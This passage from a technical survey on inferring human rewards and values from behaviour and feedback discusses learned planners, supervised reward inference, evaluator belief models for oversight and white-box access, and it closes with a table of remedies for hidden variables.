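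Known rewards can also help when the planner is hidden. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate the expert's planning. The network takes a map and a reward and produces a policy. To infer a reward, the learner holds the trained network fixed and adjusts the reward until the network's policy matches the expert's.

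Six simulated experts moved through random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or punishing squares. One expert was optimal and another was short-sighted. Two discounted hyperbolically, but only one of them foresaw its own future temptations. Of the last two, one was overconfident about where its moves would lead and the other was underconfident. Each of the six also had a noisy version.

One learner trained on 7,000 policies with known rewards and then inferred the rewards behind 1,000 more. Another had 8,000 policies without rewards. It started with a network trained to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together. This method relied on the assumption that people are close to optimal. The researchers scored each inferred reward by how well an optimal planner would do using it, as a percentage of the best possible result.

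| What the learner does | Average over all experts | Hyperbolic expert that does not foresee temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes an optimal expert | 67.0 | 86.4 |
| Assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert | 79.7 | 74.4 |
| Learns the planner from known rewards | 89.5 | 91.1 |
| Learns planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86.4 | 87.5 |
| Learns planner and rewards together, starting from nothing | 2.6 | 2.6 |
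| Uses an exact planner and assumes near-optimality | 71.9 | 96.1 |

The score of 2.6 is close to what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Watching the expert in thousands of grids did not help a learner that had no information about how the expert planned. Starting from an optimal planner was enough to avoid this problem.

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network planned imprecisely. With an optimal expert, a learner that used an exact planner scored 98.1 per cent, while the learner trained on known rewards scored 86.9. The exact planner also did better with the hyperbolic expert in the table, even though it had the wrong model of that expert. The learned planners compare better on average because the exact planner did badly with some of the other experts. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from the imprecise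 network was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias, and that learners would need a middle ground between data and known facts about human biases.

The scores may also overstate how much the learners inferred. An agent can do very well in these grids by going to the best square and staying there, so a learner that finds that square can score almost perfectly even if it estimates everything else poorly.

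### From behaviour straight to reward

A learner that has examples of behaviour with known rewards does not have to model the planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. One part of the network summarises a set of demonstrations, and another uses this summary to predict the reward in any given state. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and true rewards.

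With enough data, the prediction provably approaches the average reward of everyone who would have behaved in that way. Suppose 90 per cent of the guests in the training data who took an apple preferred apples, and the rest preferred cake but chose badly. If the preferred dish is worth 1 and the other −1, the network will predict an average reward for apple-takers of $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ for the apple and −0.8 for the cake. A host who acts on these averages will serve them apples, which is the best choice given the evidence but wrong for one in ten of these guests.

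The guarantee assumes that the network is flexible enough, that training finds the best possible fit, and that the examples cover all the relevant states. Most importantly, it assumes that the new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training data. For example, at a buffet where half the apple-takers prefer cake, the network would still predict the 0.8 it learned in training.

In simulated robot tasks, Schwarzer and colleagues used demonstrations that would mislead most learners. One expert reached for a place that was consistently offset from the goal. The network could correct for this because its training data showed how the two places were related. In a pick-and-place task, another expert only gestured towards the goal. A robot trained on the inferred reward covered 82 per cent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 per cent for one trained on the true reward.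 Standard imitation methods made no progress.

The method also performed nearly perfectly in Shah and colleagues' grids. For every type of expert, it matched or beat their learner that was given known rewards. The difficulty they found in 2019 therefore came largely from having to learn a planner and then invert it.

The cost is the labelled data. The robot experiments normally used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their true rewards, or 12.8 million labels in all. When the demonstrator circled around a wrong position, a reaching task needed much less data than picking and placing did:

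| Training data | Progress in reaching | Progress in picking and placing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,280 tasks, 10,000 labels each | 93% | 78% |
| 80 tasks, 10,000 labels each | 81% | 50% |
| 80 tasks, 100 labels each | 50% | 2% |

When the labelled states did not include places that the robot later explored, the network sometimes wrongly predicted high rewards there, and the robot learned to seek out those places.

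Researchers can get true rewards from a simulator, but they cannot observe a person's rewards directly. They can assign people a goal, such as landing between two flags, but people may plan differently for an assigned goal in a laboratory than for one of their own. If so, the guarantee does not apply to people pursuing their own goals, which is the case that matters most.

### Knowing what an evaluator believes

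People also reveal their values when they judge someone else's behaviour, and false beliefs can distort these judgements too. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the viewers thought it was holding the ball and gave it good marks.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out when a learner can correct for such errors. Their theory concerns feedback and not demonstrations, so the person is an evaluator who does not have to plan anything. The evaluator cares about certain features, and the reward object $R_\omega$ gives the value of each. For a real sequence of events $\xi$, let $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ be how strongly feature $\omega$ is present. For an observation $o$, such as a video, let $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ be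 how strongly the evaluator believes it is present. Then

$$\text{true value of } \xi = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\, R_\omega, \qquad \text{evaluator's score for } o = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\, R_\omega.$$

The learner knows the scores, the features and both sets of strengths, but not $R$. Lang and Forré call the belief model complete if every $R$ that fits the scores gives the same values to all possible events. When the learner has no other information about $R$, this is true exactly when it can write the features of every possible sequence of events as a weighted sum of beliefs:

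$$\lambda(\xi) = \sum_o Z_{\xi o}\, \epsilon(o).$$

Suppose the evaluator values a grasped ball at 5 and a broken vase at −20. In the first video, the hand hovers in front of the ball, but the evaluator believes the hand is holding it and gives a score of 5. A learner that accounts for this mistake assigns the 5 points to grasping and none to hovering. But if no video shows the vase, the scores are the same whatever value the evaluator places on a broken vase, so the model is incomplete.

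Suppose the evaluator watches a second video, believes that the hand grasped the ball and broke the vase, and gives a score of −15. Subtracting the first score gives −20 for the vase, which completes the model. This works even if the evaluator is wrong about both videos, as long as the beliefs vary enough and the learner knows what they are.

The main difficulty is knowing what people believe. Lang and Forré show that the learner can sometimes replace the true belief model with a more general one, if the general model can represent every combination of values and scores that the true model allows. If the general model is complete, the learner can still infer the correct values. They suggest building one from the internal features of a large AI model, but their paper is theoretical and does not test this.

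### Looking inside the expert

Researchers may one day be able to observe more than an expert's behaviour. Armstrong distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, the learner knows only what the expert does in each situation. White-box access adds the mechanism that produces the behaviour, and structured white-box access adds information about what the parts of the mechanism mean. He argues that white-box access alone is not enough to infer preferences.

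Knowing the mechanism could at least rule out some explanations that fit the behaviour. If a guest takes the apple out of habit, the guest's brain may not compare the dishes at all. An observer who knew this could reject both the planner that picks the best dish and the one that picks the worst.

An observer could also find out by experiment what some parts mean, without being given labels. In the poker example, Alice calls Bob's bet either because she thinks she will win or because she wants to lose. Suppose one signal in her brain rises when her cards improve and does not react to Bob's manner. That signal probably represents the strength of her hand. If she calls only when it is high, she seems to be trying to win.

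Such experiments show what a signal tracks and what it causes, but Armstrong's point is about the further step of inferring what Alice wants. She might be a compulsive gambler who calls on strong hands and wishes she could stop playing. The signals that make her call and the signals behind her regret are both part of the mechanism. An observer needs a reason to count the first as her preference and the second as a passing mood, and a more detailed picture of her brain may not provide one.

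How serious this is depends on how much people disagree about such cases. If nearly everyone would call the gambling a compulsion, a learner could assume that it is one and use the mechanism for everything else. The learner would still be assuming something, but much less than a complete theory of how Alice plans.

### Remedies for each hidden item

The table sets out these remedies, together with those from earlier sections for construals, hidden context, memory and subgoals.

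| What is hidden | Remedy | When it works | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | A second environment | The planner is known, the expert knows the new dynamics, and the rank condition holds | A constant, and feelings about things the expert cannot influence |
| Reward | Experts with different, known discount factors | They share a reward, and actions lead to sufficiently different places | A constant |
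| Reward | A known reward or average in each state | The values are correct | Whether they are correct |
| Discount factor | Several experts with different patience | They share a reward, and their choices supply enough constraints | No general proof says when this is enough |
| Internal model | Tasks with known rewards | The possible beliefs are limited and carry over to the new task | Beliefs that the known tasks do not involve |
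| Planner | Tasks with known rewards, or an assumption of near-optimality | The expert plans in the same way in each task | Biases that appear only in other tasks |
| Planner, beliefs and other causes of misleading behaviour | Many examples of behaviour labelled with rewards | New behaviour comes from the same distribution | Differences in reward that do not affect behaviour |
| Values behind an evaluator's feedback | A model of the evaluator's beliefs | The model is accurate and complete | How to get such a model |
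| Construal | A situation in which the overlooked detail does not matter | The learner knows which details the expert might overlook | Preferences that such situations do not test |
| Hidden context | Recording the missing variable | The learner knows what to record | The value of actions the expert never takes |
| Memory | Longer records | The learner has a limit on how much the expert could remember | Memories that never affect an action |
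| Subgoals | Trips that start at the suspected subgoal | Few places could be subgoals | Plans that the expert abandoned |
| Planner and its parts | Access to the mechanism | The learner can find out what the parts mean | Which parts count as preferences |
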